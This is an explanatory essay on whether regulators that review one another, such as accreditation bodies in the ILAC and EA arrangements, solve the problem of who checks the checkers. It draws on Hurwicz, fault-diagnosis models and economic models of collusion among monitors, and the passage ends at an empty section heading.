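# Regulators that evaluate each other: does mutual review answer the question of who checks the checkers?

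## The problem of who checks the checkers, and the proposal that they check each other

In peer evaluation, also called mutual review, bodies of the same kind and rank evaluate one another. Accreditation bodies (which judge whether laboratories, inspectors and certifiers are competent), national audit offices and nuclear safety regulators all do this. AI safety institutes, the government-backed offices that test advanced AI models, have recently begun testing models together.

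Peer evaluation is one answer to an old problem. An inspector can be lazy, corrupt or wrong, so somebody should inspect the inspector, but that second inspector can have the same faults. If every overseer needs an overseer, the series never ends. This is the oversight regress. Governments usually deal with it by setting up a superior body, an authority that can judge and correct an overseer and that the overseer does not judge in return. Under peer evaluation, overseers judge each other instead.

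### From a toy to the people who judge its judges

A parent who buys a toy cannot test it for safety. A 2008 US law requires makers and importers of children's products to have a third-party laboratory test those products against certain safety rules, according to *Lab Accreditation*, a guidance page from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission. "Third-party" means that the manufacturer does not own, manage or control the laboratory.

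So the parent now depends on the laboratory. The Commission accepts only laboratories accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing and calibration. An accreditation body first assesses whether the laboratory is competent in particular test methods and whether its management can keep commercial and financial pressure from affecting the results.

That leaves the accreditation body. The Commission requires it to be a full member of the mutual recognition arrangement of the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation. To join, an accreditation body must pass an evaluation by a team of peers, who according to ILAC are generally senior staff of experienced accreditation bodies. The team spends time at the applicant's office, then watches the applicant's assessors at work on real laboratories. (BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, a page from the International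 Bureau of Weights and Measures, gives 1 January 2026 as the date on which the organisation of that name took over ILAC's role.)

A laboratory checks the toy, an accreditation body checks the laboratory, and visitors from other accreditation bodies check that accreditation body. This chain has no level above the accreditation bodies. The visitors' employers had to pass the same kind of evaluation, conducted by people from yet other accreditation bodies.

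### Juvenal, Glaucon and the supply of guardians

In his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) compared two ancient views of the question. It comes from the Roman satirist Juvenal, who argued that a husband who distrusts his wife gains nothing by putting her under guard, because he cannot trust the guards either. Some five centuries earlier, Glaucon expressed the opposite view in Plato's *Republic*. When Socrates says that a guardian of the city is the last person who should get drunk, Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

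Hurwicz had a technical reason to care about this. He shared the prize for work on mechanism design, the study of which rules will lead self-interested people to a desired result. Models in this field often let players choose only among permitted moves. If no player can gain by switching from one permitted move to another, the players are in a Nash equilibrium, and some economists concluded that such an equilibrium enforces itself. Hurwicz disagreed, because real players can also cheat. What he called the "true game" includes illegal moves as well as legal ones, and enforcement succeeds only if the illegal ones are less attractive. Making them less attractive requires a guardian, who also has illegal moves available, such as taking a bribe or staying at home.

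Juvenal's question therefore seems to require a second level of guardians to watch the first, then a third to watch the second, and so on. Hurwicz observed that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". One guardian can watch several others, which reduces the number needed, but the guardians may then run out of capacity. Taken at face value, the argument implies that no rule can ever be enforced.

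Yet people do obey many rules, if imperfectly. Hurwicz called this observation "casual empiricism" and thought it was enough to show that the series of checkers must stop somewhere.

### Where the series can stop

The chain of checkers can stop at a thing instead of a person. Hurwicz mentions the spikes in car parks that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. He also mentions that some tribes in Washington state once punished culprits by leaving them without a boat on an island too far out to swim back from. Neither method needs a guard on duty. He ranked such devices as perhaps the least important option, but nobody can bribe them, which matters a great deal for peer evaluation.

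The chain of checkers can also stop at a person of good character. Hurwicz invented the word "intervenor" for people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have the means (power, money, charisma, public respect) to discourage it in others. Well-functioning societies try to pick their judges from among them. On this reading, Glaucon assumed that all guardians are intervenors and Juvenal assumed that none are, while Hurwicz thought that intervenors exist but are rare.

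Voters can also end the chain of checkers. Even if the officials who enforce a law and their supervisors are all corrupt, elected supervisors have a reason to make the officials behave, because citizens can vote the supervisors out. Hurwicz adds in passing that the officials also guard the citizens. His democratic solution is therefore already a loop, though its members differ greatly in kind and in power.

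Elections are not essential. In another of Hurwicz's examples, the staff of an agency took bribes and passed a percentage up to their supervisors, who passed a percentage up to theirs. Higher judicial officials, who were not elected, set up a sting and had the culprits arrested, which advanced the officials' careers and protected them from blame. Their self-interest was enough to stop the corruption, but only because someone outside the agency was ready to reward them for it.

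Another answer is a last authority, a body whose judgement counts as final. Hurwicz associates this answer with Thomas Hobbes, who held that enforcement needs a sovereign outside the group, and notes that Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner disagreed, stressing that members of a group can enforce rules on one another. Public bodies often name last authorities. European co-operation for Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, calls accreditation the "last level of control in the conformity assessment chain". In the American toy chain, the Commission decides whether a manufacturer may use its own laboratory. CPSC explains that such a laboratory needs both the usual accreditation and a formal finding by the Commission that it would protect consumers at least as well as an independent one. The laboratory must also tell the Commission immediately about any attempt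 to influence its results.

Naming a final authority settles who decides, but it does not show that the authority decides well. Braithwaite (2006) bases the case against hierarchy on this gap in *Accountability and Responsibility Through Restorative Justice*, writing that police departments and whole states are like fish in that "they rot from the head down". In a hierarchy, the only remedy for a corrupt guardian at the top is to add another guardian above, who could also become corrupt.

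### The circle of guards

Hurwicz describes the circle in a single paragraph. Guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches both guard 3 and the treasure. Three guards are therefore enough to leave nobody unwatched. The arrangement works on the condition that "watching" implies "being successful in creating truthful behavior".

The argument depends almost entirely on that condition. Suppose that each guard does the job properly exactly when the guard watching them does. Then the circle is stable if all three guards do their jobs, but it is just as stable if none of them does. The circular arrangement is the same in both cases, so it gives no reason to expect the good one. Hurwicz makes a similar point about enforcement elsewhere in the lecture, where he remarks that when everyone else is breaking the rules, even a normally law-abiding player may see no advantage in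 keeping them.

A single guard who stays awake regardless would change this. If guard 1 is such a person, guard 3 is watched by someone awake and does the job, so guard 2 does too. Hurwicz allows for this, since any guard in the circle can also be an intervenor. But then the treasure is safe because of guard 1's character, and the circle only spreads the effect to the other guards.

In Hurwicz's version, each guard has one watcher. Braithwaite, who works on regulation and criminal justice, proposes in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics* (2005) that every guardian hold all the others to account, so that one guardian who fails to do its job does less damage. His guardians are also of different kinds, including courts, ombudsmen, audit offices, ministers and campaigning groups. Newspapers and courts have differently trained staff and different sources of funding, so they are unlikely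 to miss the same thing for the same reason.

Peer evaluation gives up most of that variety in exchange for expertise, because few people can judge a nuclear regulator's work as well as another nuclear regulator can. It is also more vulnerable to shared error and collusion. In shared error, the reviewer and the reviewed regulator make the same mistake for the same reason, so their agreement hides it. In collusion, they agree, explicitly or tacitly, to overlook each other's faults. This can happen simply because this year's reviewer expects to be reviewed next year.

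Braithwaite himself thinks that a circle still needs outsiders. He warns that people who deliberate face to face are prone to groupthink, and he also wants a separate source of power outside each circle. He cites a finding by Declan Roche, who studied 25 restorative justice programmes (meetings of offenders, victims and their families) in six countries. Accountability among the people in the room more often led to interventions against outcomes that were too harsh, while accountability to courts and prosecutors more often led to interventions against outcomes that were too lenient. These meetings are very different from visits by teams of regulators, so the comparison is only suggestive, but leniency is the fault one would most fear when colleagues review each other.

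### Ending the regress or moving it

Philosophers have long argued about regresses like this, mostly about beliefs. If each belief needs another to justify it, what justifies them all? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* illustrates the worry with a bag of sugar. Anne borrows the bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on. If the line is finite, Anne's sugar came from the person at the far end, who is now a bag short. If the line is endless, Anne has a bag and nobody is short of one, so the sugar came from nowhere.

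Having regulators review each other in a circle does not solve the problem if each review only passes on the reviewer's good name. If Anne borrows sugar from Breanna, Breanna from Craig, and Craig from Anne, none of them has any sugar unless one had some to begin with. Similarly, if body A is considered sound because B approved it, B because C did, and C because A did, these approvals give someone with no prior opinion of the three bodies no reason to trust any of them.

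There are two ways to do better. One is a holistic explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from a merely circular one. On Laurence BonJour's account, a whole system of beliefs is justified because it coheres, and each belief gets its justification from belonging to the system, not from another belief that it justifies in turn. The institutional counterpart would be a pattern of reviews that is hard to explain unless the members are competent. Many reviewers with no chance to coordinate and nothing to gain from leniency would examine the same body and reach compatible findings, some of them unflattering. Together, the reviews would support trust that no single review could. But agreement is evidence only if the reviewers could have disagreed, and both shared error and collusion easily produce agreement.

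The other way is to bring in an outside check, meaning evidence about a body's work that does not depend on its peers' opinion, such as a test whose answer is known. If a laboratory receives a sample with a known lead content and reports the wrong figure, anyone can see the error, whatever they think of the person who sent the sample.

We can therefore test each case by asking whether a stranger would still have good reason to trust each member if only the reviews remained, without the ministry, the court, the voters or the samples with known answers. If so, mutual review has *ended* the regress, but if trust depends on something outside the group, mutual review has *moved* the regress there. It seems to have moved it for Europe's accreditation bodies. They evaluate one another, but the European Commission and the member states oversee the system, according to European co-operation for Accreditation's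 *Peer evaluation*.

Moving the regress can still be an improvement, because some places to end it are better than others. A known sample is better than a committee's reputation, and voters may be better than either. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in a 2002 Reith lecture that the question of who will guard the guardians has no complete answer, and that even elaborate safeguards must ultimately be backed by trust. If that is right, it is useful to find out what the reputation of regulators who review each other ultimately depends on, and whether that is reliable enough to justify trusting them.

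Four questions help to find out. The first is who picks the reviewers. A body that chooses its own, or that swaps visits with the same few partners, can get a gentle review without anyone asking for one. The second is what the reviewers compare the work with: their own sense of good practice, a written standard or a known answer. Only a known answer will reliably expose an error that the whole profession shares, since members of the profession usually write the standard too.

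The third question is who sees the result. Voters, ministers and the parent with the toy cannot act on a report that only the regulators see. The last question is what happens after a bad result. In Hurwicz's terms, cheating has to become less attractive than honest work, and a finding that carries no penalty will not make it so. When regulators review each other as equals, those who would have to impose the penalty know that they will be reviewed too, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

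## What formal models say about monitors who check one another

Hurwicz's circle of guards works only if watching a guard makes that guard honest. Researchers in two fields have studied when it does. Since the 1960s, computer engineers have studied what mutual tests can reveal when some of the testers are broken. Economists have studied whether monitors have any reason to look carefully and report the truth. A circle can fail because honest reviewers are unable to work out who is at fault, or because reviewers who do know keep quiet.

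### Tests by testers who may be broken

Preparata, Metze and Chien set out the basic model for computer maintenance in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (1966), which they published as an article the following year. They expected the next generation of machines to consist of units complex enough to test one another, but the results of tests run by a broken unit are unreliable.

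In the model, each unit is either sound or faulty, and a unit that tests another returns a verdict of "sound" or "faulty". A sound tester is always right, but a faulty one may return either verdict, regardless of the tested unit's true state. Someone must then work out from all the verdicts which units are faulty, without knowing in advance which verdicts to believe.

*Corruption Detection on Networks* (Alon, Mossel and Pemantle, 2015) applies the same model to institutions that audit each other, such as the government agencies of a country or the banks of the EU. The faulty members are now corrupt rather than broken, so they can coordinate, clear one another, or report accurately on some neighbours to build a reputation for honesty. This does not change the mathematics, because a faulty tester in the original model could already return any verdict.

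Take three offices in a ring, where A tests B, B tests C and C tests A. If at most one office is faulty, there are four possibilities:

| Faulty office | A's verdict on B | B's verdict on C | C's verdict on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | sound | sound | sound |
| A | either | sound | faulty |
| B | faulty | either | sound |
| C | sound | faulty | either |

No set of verdicts fits more than one row, so the verdicts always identify the faulty office. For example, if B clears C and C accuses A, then A is the faulty office, whatever A says about B.

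Now suppose that two offices are faulty and that every office calls the next one faulty. If A is the sound one, B is faulty because A's verdict is correct, and C is faulty because it wrongly accused A. The same reasoning works if B or C is the sound one. The verdicts are identical in all three cases, so they cannot show which office is sound.

If two offices test only each other, their verdicts may not reveal which one is faulty, even when only one is. If each calls the other faulty, one of them may well be right, but the verdicts don't show which. A faulty office would reveal its fault if it called its accuser sound, because a sound accuser's charge would be true, and a sound office would not clear a faulty accuser. It can avoid this by calling its accuser faulty too.

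Suppose A reviews B, B reviews C and C reviews A, and all the verdicts are favourable. If A is sound, its verdict on B is correct, so B is sound, and therefore C is too. If A is faulty, C must be faulty for having cleared A, and B must be faulty for having cleared C. The offices are therefore either all sound or all faulty. Preparata and colleagues noted that this holds for a ring of any length. Ruling out the second case requires assuming that at least one office is sound, which the reviews cannot establish.

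### How many sound offices, and who should test whom

Let *n* be the number of offices and *t* the largest number that might be faulty. Preparata and colleagues proved that nobody can be sure of identifying every faulty office unless *n* ≥ 2*t* + 1, which means that the sound offices must be a majority. For example, suppose that up to two of four offices may be faulty. If the offices form two pairs, and each pair vouches for itself and condemns the other, either pair could be the sound one.

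A sound majority is also enough if every office tests every other. Suppose at most two of five offices are faulty. The three or more sound offices will all clear one another. Any three offices that all clear one another must be either all sound or all faulty, and they cannot all be faulty because at most two are. They are therefore sound, and their verdicts on the remaining offices are true.

Full mutual testing is expensive, so it matters how few tests are enough. At least *t* others must test each office. With fewer testers, all of them might be faulty, leaving no reliable verdict on the office. Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, proved that a sound majority and *t* testers for each unit are sufficient if no two units test each other. Otherwise, a further condition applies.

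An example shows why reciprocal testing does harm. Five offices sit in a circle, up to two of them are faulty, and each tests the next two. There are ten tests, every office has two testers, and no office tests its own tester. The verdicts always reveal every faulty office. Now keep the number of tests but rearrange them:

- A tests B and C.
- B tests A and C.
- C tests D and E.
- D tests A and E.
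- E tests B and D.

Every office still has two testers. Suppose A and B clear each other and call C faulty, D clears A, E clears B, and D and E accuse each other. C must be faulty, and so must either D or E. But the only other tester of D and E is C, whose results can't be trusted, so nobody can tell which of the two is faulty.

*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020), which uses the model to find faults in the sensing systems of self-driving cars, gives the condition in full. For every whole number *p* from 0 to *t* − 1, any group of *n* − 2*t* + *p* offices must together test more than *p* offices outside the group. In the example, *p* = 1 gives groups of two, which must each test at least two outsiders. A and B form such a group, but apart from each other they test only C.

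A plain ring with one tester per office uses the fewest tests, but it can reach only a weaker goal. Preparata and colleagues considered systems in which the verdicts are enough to identify at least one faulty unit, which an engineer can replace before testing again. A ring of five can do this with up to two faulty units. For larger numbers, the ring size that guarantees success grows roughly with the square of the number of faults. For ten faulty units, they could guarantee success only in rings of 37 or more, although working units would outnumber faulty ones in a ring of 21.

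Mutual review is also weak when regulators form closed clubs. Suppose a thousand offices are divided into a hundred clubs of ten, each club reviews only its own members, and at most ten offices are corrupt. If every review is favourable, any one of the clubs might consist entirely of corrupt offices, so nobody could name a single office that is certainly sound, although at least 99% of them are. Alon and colleagues proved a general version of this result, which also covers networks that would break into small pieces if a few members left. Certainty is a demanding standard, though, and an office picked at random would still very probably be sound.

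Alon and colleagues also found a remedy, which is to spread the links so widely that no large part of the network is nearly cut off from the rest. A truthful majority of any size then makes it possible to classify almost every member correctly, and the number of reviews per member need not grow with the network. They add that it may be desirable to avoid short inspection cycles altogether, and show that networks without them can work just as well.

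In the original model, a central entity outside the system collects the test results and makes the diagnosis (Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues, *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors*, 2022). A 1984 model by Hosseini, Kuhl and Reddy removed that entity, so that units exchange results and each sound unit makes its own diagnosis. A sound unit accepts reports only from neighbours that it has tested and found sound (Thulasiraman and Su, *Diagnosis in a Network of Processors*). Each unit then needs *t* + 1 testers instead of *t*. This helps the regulators more than the public, because an honest regulator can start from its own tests, while a member of the public has none and is still in the position of the outside reader.

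### Witnesses who agree

In the theory of knowledge, C. I. Lewis made a parallel argument about witnesses in the 1940s. He argued that when several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the story can become very probable, because they would be unlikely to all invent the same thing. Erik Olsson later concluded that this argument requires each witness to have some credibility of their own and to err independently of the others.

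The value of additional reviews depends on how accurate and independent the reviewers are, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that half of all offices are sound and that a reviewer judges an office correctly four times out of five. After one favourable review, the chance that the office is sound is 80%. It rises to 94% after two independent favourable reviews and 98.5% after three. If the reviewers are right only half the time, the chance stays at 50% however many of them approve. If the second and third reviewers merely copy the first, it stays at 80%.

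If one unsound office in ten has a defect that the whole profession has learned to overlook, every reviewer will pass that office. Three favourable reviews then leave an 83% chance that an office is sound, instead of 98.5%. Adding reviewers eventually makes unanimous approval less reassuring. Each reviewer wrongly faults one sound office in five, so all eleven of a sound office's reviewers would approve it only about 9% of the time. All eleven would approve an unsound office about 10% of the time, almost entirely because of the shared blind spot, so their unanimous approval would be a slight reason to distrust the office.

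Shared error also undermines the assumption that most monitors are sound. Pelc and Upfal (1998), in *Reliable Fault Diagnosis with Few Tests*, studied a version of the model in which each unit is independently faulty with the same probability, below one half. With an odd number of units, no method of interpreting the verdicts can guarantee an error rate below the chance that most of the units are faulty. That chance shrinks quickly as the group grows. The middle column below shows this chance for offices that each have a 20% chance of being faulty. The right-hand column adds a 5% chance that a common cause makes all of them faulty at once.

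| Number of offices | Most are faulty, independent faults | Most are faulty, with a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.4% | 14.9% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 5.1% |

A larger circle of monitors is much safer if their faults are independent, but a common cause of faults keeps the risk at 5% or more, even in a circle of a thousand.

Independent errors can partly make up for the lack of a reliable majority. *Diagnosis of Clustered Faults and Wafer Testing* (Huang, Agarwal and Thulasiraman, 1998) describes a method for testing the chips on a silicon wafer by giving neighbouring chips the same job and comparing their answers. The method passes every chip in a faction above a certain size, where a faction is a cluster of chips whose answers match one another but differ from those of the surrounding chips. By the paper's analysis, this classifies almost all chips correctly even when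 far fewer than half of them work. This works because chips can be wrong in many ways, so two broken ones seldom give the same wrong answer. A design flaw common to all the chips would remove that advantage, because the broken chips would then give matching answers and form a faction of their own.

A hostile review does not prove independence either. *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't* (2018) treats the corrupt members of a network as a party with a common goal. Some of the party's best strategies sacrifice members by having them denounce each other, which makes it harder for an investigator to find anyone truthful. Occasional harsh reports within a circle of regulators therefore do not show that its members are honest, though they do rule out the simplest form of collusion, in which everybody praises everybody.

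### Auditing the auditors in a ring

All of this assumes that a sound reviewer will do the work and report the result. Levine and Modica (2016), in *Peer discipline and incentives within groups*, drop that assumption. In their model, group members are self-interested, auditing takes effort, and no higher authority supervises them. They answer Juvenal's question of who guards the guardians by concluding that the guardians must guard each other and that the game must have no definite ending.

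The members first agree on how everyone should behave, for example that each will contribute to a common project. Each member then acts once. An audit round may follow, in which each member audits the neighbour on one side. The auditor sees a good or bad sign of what the neighbour did, and a bad sign leads to punishment. The signs are unreliable, so honest members are sometimes punished too. After each round, chance decides whether there will be another. In a second round, the auditors check whether their neighbours carried out the first audit, in a third, whether they carried out the second, and so on.

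This scheme works only if the rounds have no known end. If everyone knew which round was the last, nobody would audit in it, because nobody would check their work afterward. Auditors in the round before would then go unchecked too, so they would not audit either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Levine and Modica's first theorem gives three conditions under which the scheme can hold together:

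1. The punishment must be at least as large as the gain from misbehaving divided by the amount by which misbehaving raises the chance of a bad sign.
2. The cost of the first audit, as a share of the punishment, must not exceed the amount by which skipping an audit raises the chance of a bad sign.
3. The cost of each later audit, as a share of the punishment, must be strictly smaller than that same amount.

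Suppose that a member gains 10 by shirking and that shirking raises the chance of a bad sign from 10% to 60%. The punishment must then be at least 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20. If it is 50, the first audit round needs to take place only 40% of the time. Suppose also that each audit costs 5 and that skipping one raises the chance of a bad sign from 10% to 40%. The cost is a tenth of the punishment, which is less than the 0.3 increase in the chance of a bad sign, so the conditions on auditing hold as well. Each audit round then needs to be followed by another with a probability of only ⅓. A member who skips an audit saves 5 but adds ⅓ × 0.3 × 50 = 5 to the expected punishment, and so gains nothing by skipping.

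With these numbers, the oversight regress seems to be a surprisingly small burden. The series of audits has no fixed end, but it averages only 0.6 rounds. Each member loses 6 on average, 3 from auditing effort and 3 from undeserved punishment. However, the scheme would collapse if an audit took 20 units of effort instead of 5. Skipping it would save a member 20, while the added punishment would be at most 0.3 × 50 = 15, even if another round were certain.

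A group of equals can therefore discipline itself without a superior body. But the group in the model enforces its own interest, which may not be the public's. Levine and Modica call the group "collusive", and their examples include farm lobbies, unions that ostracise members and criminal gangs that beat them. If the members of a review circle would all be better off with lenient reviews, they could use the same ring of audits to punish any member who found too many problems.

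Once everyone has acted, the audits can only waste the members' time and cause them pain, so all of them would gain by meeting again and cancelling the remaining rounds. If they can foresee such a meeting, the threat of audits won't deter them in the first place. Levine and Modica conclude that it must be hard for the group to collude a second time. As an extreme example, they imagine members smashing their phones with a hammer at the end of the first meeting. Regulators who sit on the same committees every few months, however, can meet again with almost no effort.

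### Bribes along a chain

In Levine and Modica's ring, a bad sign automatically leads to punishment, so an auditor cannot offer to ignore it in return for a favour. Strulovici (2021) allows such deals in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* and reaches a much more pessimistic result.

His monitors form a chain, with a new person at each step. The first monitor can investigate a possible crime, at a cost, and then either accuse the suspect or report that nothing turned up. An accusation brings in a second monitor, who can investigate whether the first one made the accusation up. If the second monitor accuses the first, a third investigates the second, and so on. A monitor earns a reward for making an accusation, and the person accused pays a penalty. An investigation of a guilty person succeeds with probability below one. A monitor who finds wrongdoing can offer to hide it for a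 price.

The result comes from two pressures that pull against each other. The first is bribery. A guilty person will pay any amount up to the penalty to keep a discovery secret. To prevent the deal, the reward for reporting must be at least as large as the penalty that the report would trigger. (It must also compensate for the risk that the next monitor will make a false accusation in return.)

The second pressure is fabrication. A large reward tempts a monitor to accuse without investigating. The only deterrent is the chance, *q*, that the next monitor will accuse the fabricator in turn. Fabrication is unattractive only if *q* times the penalty for a false accusation is at least as large as the reward for making one.

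If the reward at one step is *R*, the penalty for inventing an accusation there must be at least *R*/*q*. The reward at the next step must be at least as large as that penalty, by the bribery argument, so it is also at least *R*/*q*. Because *q* is less than one, rewards keep rising along the chain.

Strulovici also shows that *q* cannot creep so close to one that the growth dies out. Write *c* for the cost of an investigation, λ for the chance that it succeeds and *R̄* for an upper limit on rewards. A monitor will investigate honestly only if the next one does so with a probability of at least *c*/*R̄*. Even if the next monitor makes an accusation in all other cases, *q* is at most λ(*c*/*R̄*) + (1 − *c*/*R̄*). Each reward must then be at least *G* times the one before, where

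*G* = 1 / [λ(*c*/*R̄*) + (1 − *c*/*R̄*)].

Suppose an investigation costs 10 and succeeds 80% of the time, and no reward can exceed 100. Then *c*/*R̄* is 0.1, and *G* is 1 / (0.08 + 0.9), or about 1.02, so rewards must grow by at least 2% per step. Starting from 50, they exceed the limit at the 35th step. Raising the limit to 1,000 lowers the minimum growth to about 0.2% per step, but the rewards still exceed the limit after roughly 1,500 steps.

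Once the limit makes honest investigation impossible at some step, the monitor before that step, knowing that the next one will not investigate honestly, has no reason to do so either. The same is then true of each earlier monitor, so honest investigation disappears from the entire chain, including its first link. Strulovici concludes that no one will guard the guardians when rewards are bounded and neighbours can bribe each other.

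The theorem assumes that monitors have no ethical motives, and Strulovici takes the result as evidence that institutions need some people who do. The growth also depends on imperfect detection, because *G* equals one if every investigation of a guilty person succeeds. The collapse occurs because monitors reason back from steps that hardly any real case would reach. Officials may not reason that far ahead, though the tension between bribery and fabrication already exists at the first step. Strulovici suggests that two or more monitors at each level might make collusion harder, but they would have to agree on their findings.

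Most importantly, the theorem covers only chains, in which a new monitor checks each monitor, and not circles. Strulovici objects to Hurwicz's circle separately, in his introduction, where he writes that it "seems vulnerable to collusion" because its members have indirect control over their own monitors. That is plausible, but he does not model it. Members can also pressure a monitor without offering a bribe. Chassang and Padró i Miquel study cases in which a misbehaving agent can credibly threaten to retaliate against anyone likely to report. Members of a circle have an obvious chance to retaliate at the next review.

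Strulovici's companion paper, *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (2020), considers whether a decentralised structure that is immune to collusion could work without ethical people. The answer depends on how much evidence is available. Reproducible scientific evidence is the favourable case, since anyone who doubts a result can repeat the experiment. For the same reason, a repeatable measurement has an advantage over a reviewer's impression of how well an office is run.

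### A question with a secret answer

A monitor's reward can also depend on the accuracy of the verdict instead of the verdict itself. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010), a working version of an article published in 2012, introduces the idea with the example of a restaurant. Ann, the owner, is too busy to check every night that the money in the till matches the bills, so she hires Bob to do it. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, or for finding none, he will report whichever result earns the bonus without looking. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but no reason to count the money either.

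In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes some money from the till now and then. If she has taken money, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch. If she hasn't, she pays him only if he reports none, so he can be sure of his pay only by counting.

The formal version has a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. The owner usually tells Friday to work but occasionally, in secret, tells him to shirk. Robinson is paid only if his report matches the instruction. Suppose that monitoring costs Robinson one dollar in effort and that Friday is told to work nine times out of ten. Robinson gets $1.11 for correctly reporting work and $10 for correctly reporting shirking. If he monitors, he expects two dollars in pay, which leaves one dollar after his effort. If he rests and always gives the same report, he also expects one dollar. Slightly higher payments would make monitoring the better choice. Correctly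 reporting shirking has to pay much more than correctly reporting work, because otherwise Robinson could rest and always report work.

Rahman found many real examples of this contract. The US Transportation Security Administration adds images of bombs to its baggage inspectors' screens, and some police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers on patrol to see who hands them in. These are outside checks, since whoever plants the image or wallet already knows the right answer.

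The contract still needs someone above the monitor. The owner must set what Rahman calls the "trick question", keep the answer secret and pay as promised. Rahman explains why neither Robinson nor Friday can do this. If Robinson were the owner, he would not verify Friday's effort, because he would have to pay Friday himself. If Friday were the owner, he would have to set the trick question himself, and he could avoid paying Robinson by disobeying his own instruction. Even with a separate owner, Friday could tell Robinson what his instruction was, and both could then rest and still be paid. Strulovici adds that the principal and the worker could collude as well.

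The economists Alchian and Demsetz had argued that the final monitor should be the owner. Rahman's contract shows that a hired monitor can have good incentives too, but it reintroduces a principal, whose honesty the model assumes. This principal needs much less expertise than a full superior body would. To check Bob, Ann only has to remember what she took out of the till, not count it better than he does.

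### What a real circle would need

The models make different assumptions, and none describes an actual group of regulators, but they point to four conditions that real regulators who review one another would have to meet.

1. *Most members must be sound.* The reviews cannot establish this, since a circle of faulty members can produce the same favourable verdicts. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, for example from entry requirements that somebody outside the circle enforces, or from tests with known answers.

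2. *Their errors must be independent.* Members who learned from the same manual, hire from the same schools or rely on the same supplier's data may all miss the same defect. Adding more members of the same kind does not help. Reviewers with a different training might, and so might an outside check.

3. *Reviewers must not be paired with those they review.* Direct swaps are the worst case, but small closed clubs have a similar weakness. Long cycles, several reviewers for each member and assignments that the members do not control all make it harder to return a favour or a blow.

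4. *Failing to report must cost the reviewer something.* Someone has to check later whether the reviewer did the work, and the expected penalty has to outweigh both the effort saved and any favour that a colleague can offer for silence. If the members set that penalty themselves, they must also be unable to cancel it cheaply when it falls due.

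## How national accreditation bodies evaluate each other

Accreditation bodies send assessors to the organisations they accredit and act when one falls short. On 26 February 2026, for example, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) suspended the entire accreditation of the British Board of Agrément, which certifies building products. The suspension stays in force until the Board resolves the problems UKAS found, according to the *United Kingdom Accreditation Service statement on BBA suspension*.

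Most accreditations belong to laboratories. The 44 signatories to the multilateral agreement run by European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) accounted for 35,435 accreditations in 2025, according to EA's *MLA Report 2025* (2026). Of these, 16,674 were for testing, 6,591 for inspection and 3,905 for medical examinations.

### Why a certificate has to count abroad

Suppose a Portuguese laboratory tests a machine for a factory that wants to sell it in Finland. If Finnish officials cannot tell whether Portugal's accreditation body does its job, they may ask for a second test at a Finnish laboratory. Officials in every other export market may do the same, and the factory pays for each test. A mutual recognition arrangement is meant to remove that cost. Each accreditation body that signs it agrees to treat the others' accreditations as equivalent to its own.

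Within the European Economic Area (EEA), a 2008 EU regulation requires national authorities to recognise any accreditation body in the area that has passed EA's peer evaluation. They must also accept reports and certificates from the organisations which that body accredits. A vote among accreditation bodies therefore decides whose test results a national authority, such as a Finnish ministry, has to accept.

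Regulators sometimes accept accreditation from only a smaller group of bodies. Since January 2026, the EU has put a carbon price on imports of steel, cement and some other goods, and an independent verifier must confirm the emissions. EA (2026) explains that the verifier needs accreditation from a body in the EU or EEA. A verifier elsewhere has to apply to one of these bodies, even if its home accreditation body has a good reputation.

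### The standard and the self-assessment

Every body in these arrangements must meet ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies. The standard covers a body's legal status, finances and impartiality, the competence of its assessors, each step from application to decision, and the handling of complaints. One clause requires a body that has evidence of fraud by a client to begin withdrawing that client's accreditation. The US accreditation body ANAB quotes this clause in its *Termination or Withdrawal Due to Fraud, Concealment, False Information*.

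The rules for checking compliance come from ILAC and its counterpart for certifiers, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), with which it has now merged. They published the current issue, known as A2, on 10 September 2025, and it becomes mandatory in March 2027 (IAF/ILAC, 2025). The main changes include more freedom for regional groups and a "risk-based approach" that puts more effort where problems are more likely or more serious (IAF, 2025). Regional groups conduct most evaluations and write their own procedures, which must be consistent with A2. The Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation issued its version in February 2026, and it is stricter than A2 on several points (APAC, 2026). EA was still revising its procedure that summer.

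An applicant must have handled at least one accreditation case in each field for which it seeks recognition. APAC asks more of new applicants, which need three years of full operation and at least two accredited organisations in each field.

The applicant then describes its own work in a template from IAF/ILAC (2023) that follows ISO/IEC 17011 heading by heading. It sends this description to the evaluators, with supporting documents, at least three months before the visit. The evaluators check the description against what they see and add their conclusions, and the amended document becomes the evaluation report.

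### Choosing the team

The evaluated body does not choose its evaluators. In the Asia-Pacific group, a management committee picks a team leader, who proposes the other members for the committee's approval. In Europe, EA's secretariat appoints the team. The evaluated body learns the names in advance and can object.

Evaluators come from a register of qualified people. Nobody may join a team if they have worked for the evaluated body, or advised it as a consultant, in the previous three years. Each team should represent a cross-section of member bodies, preferably with no more than two evaluators from any one economy, and should include no more than two first-time evaluators.

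These teams are large. The 17 European evaluations in 2025 took 1,123 person-days, or about 66 each. The evaluated body pays for travel and hotels under APAC's rules, but the evaluators' employers donate their staff's time.

### A week of watching

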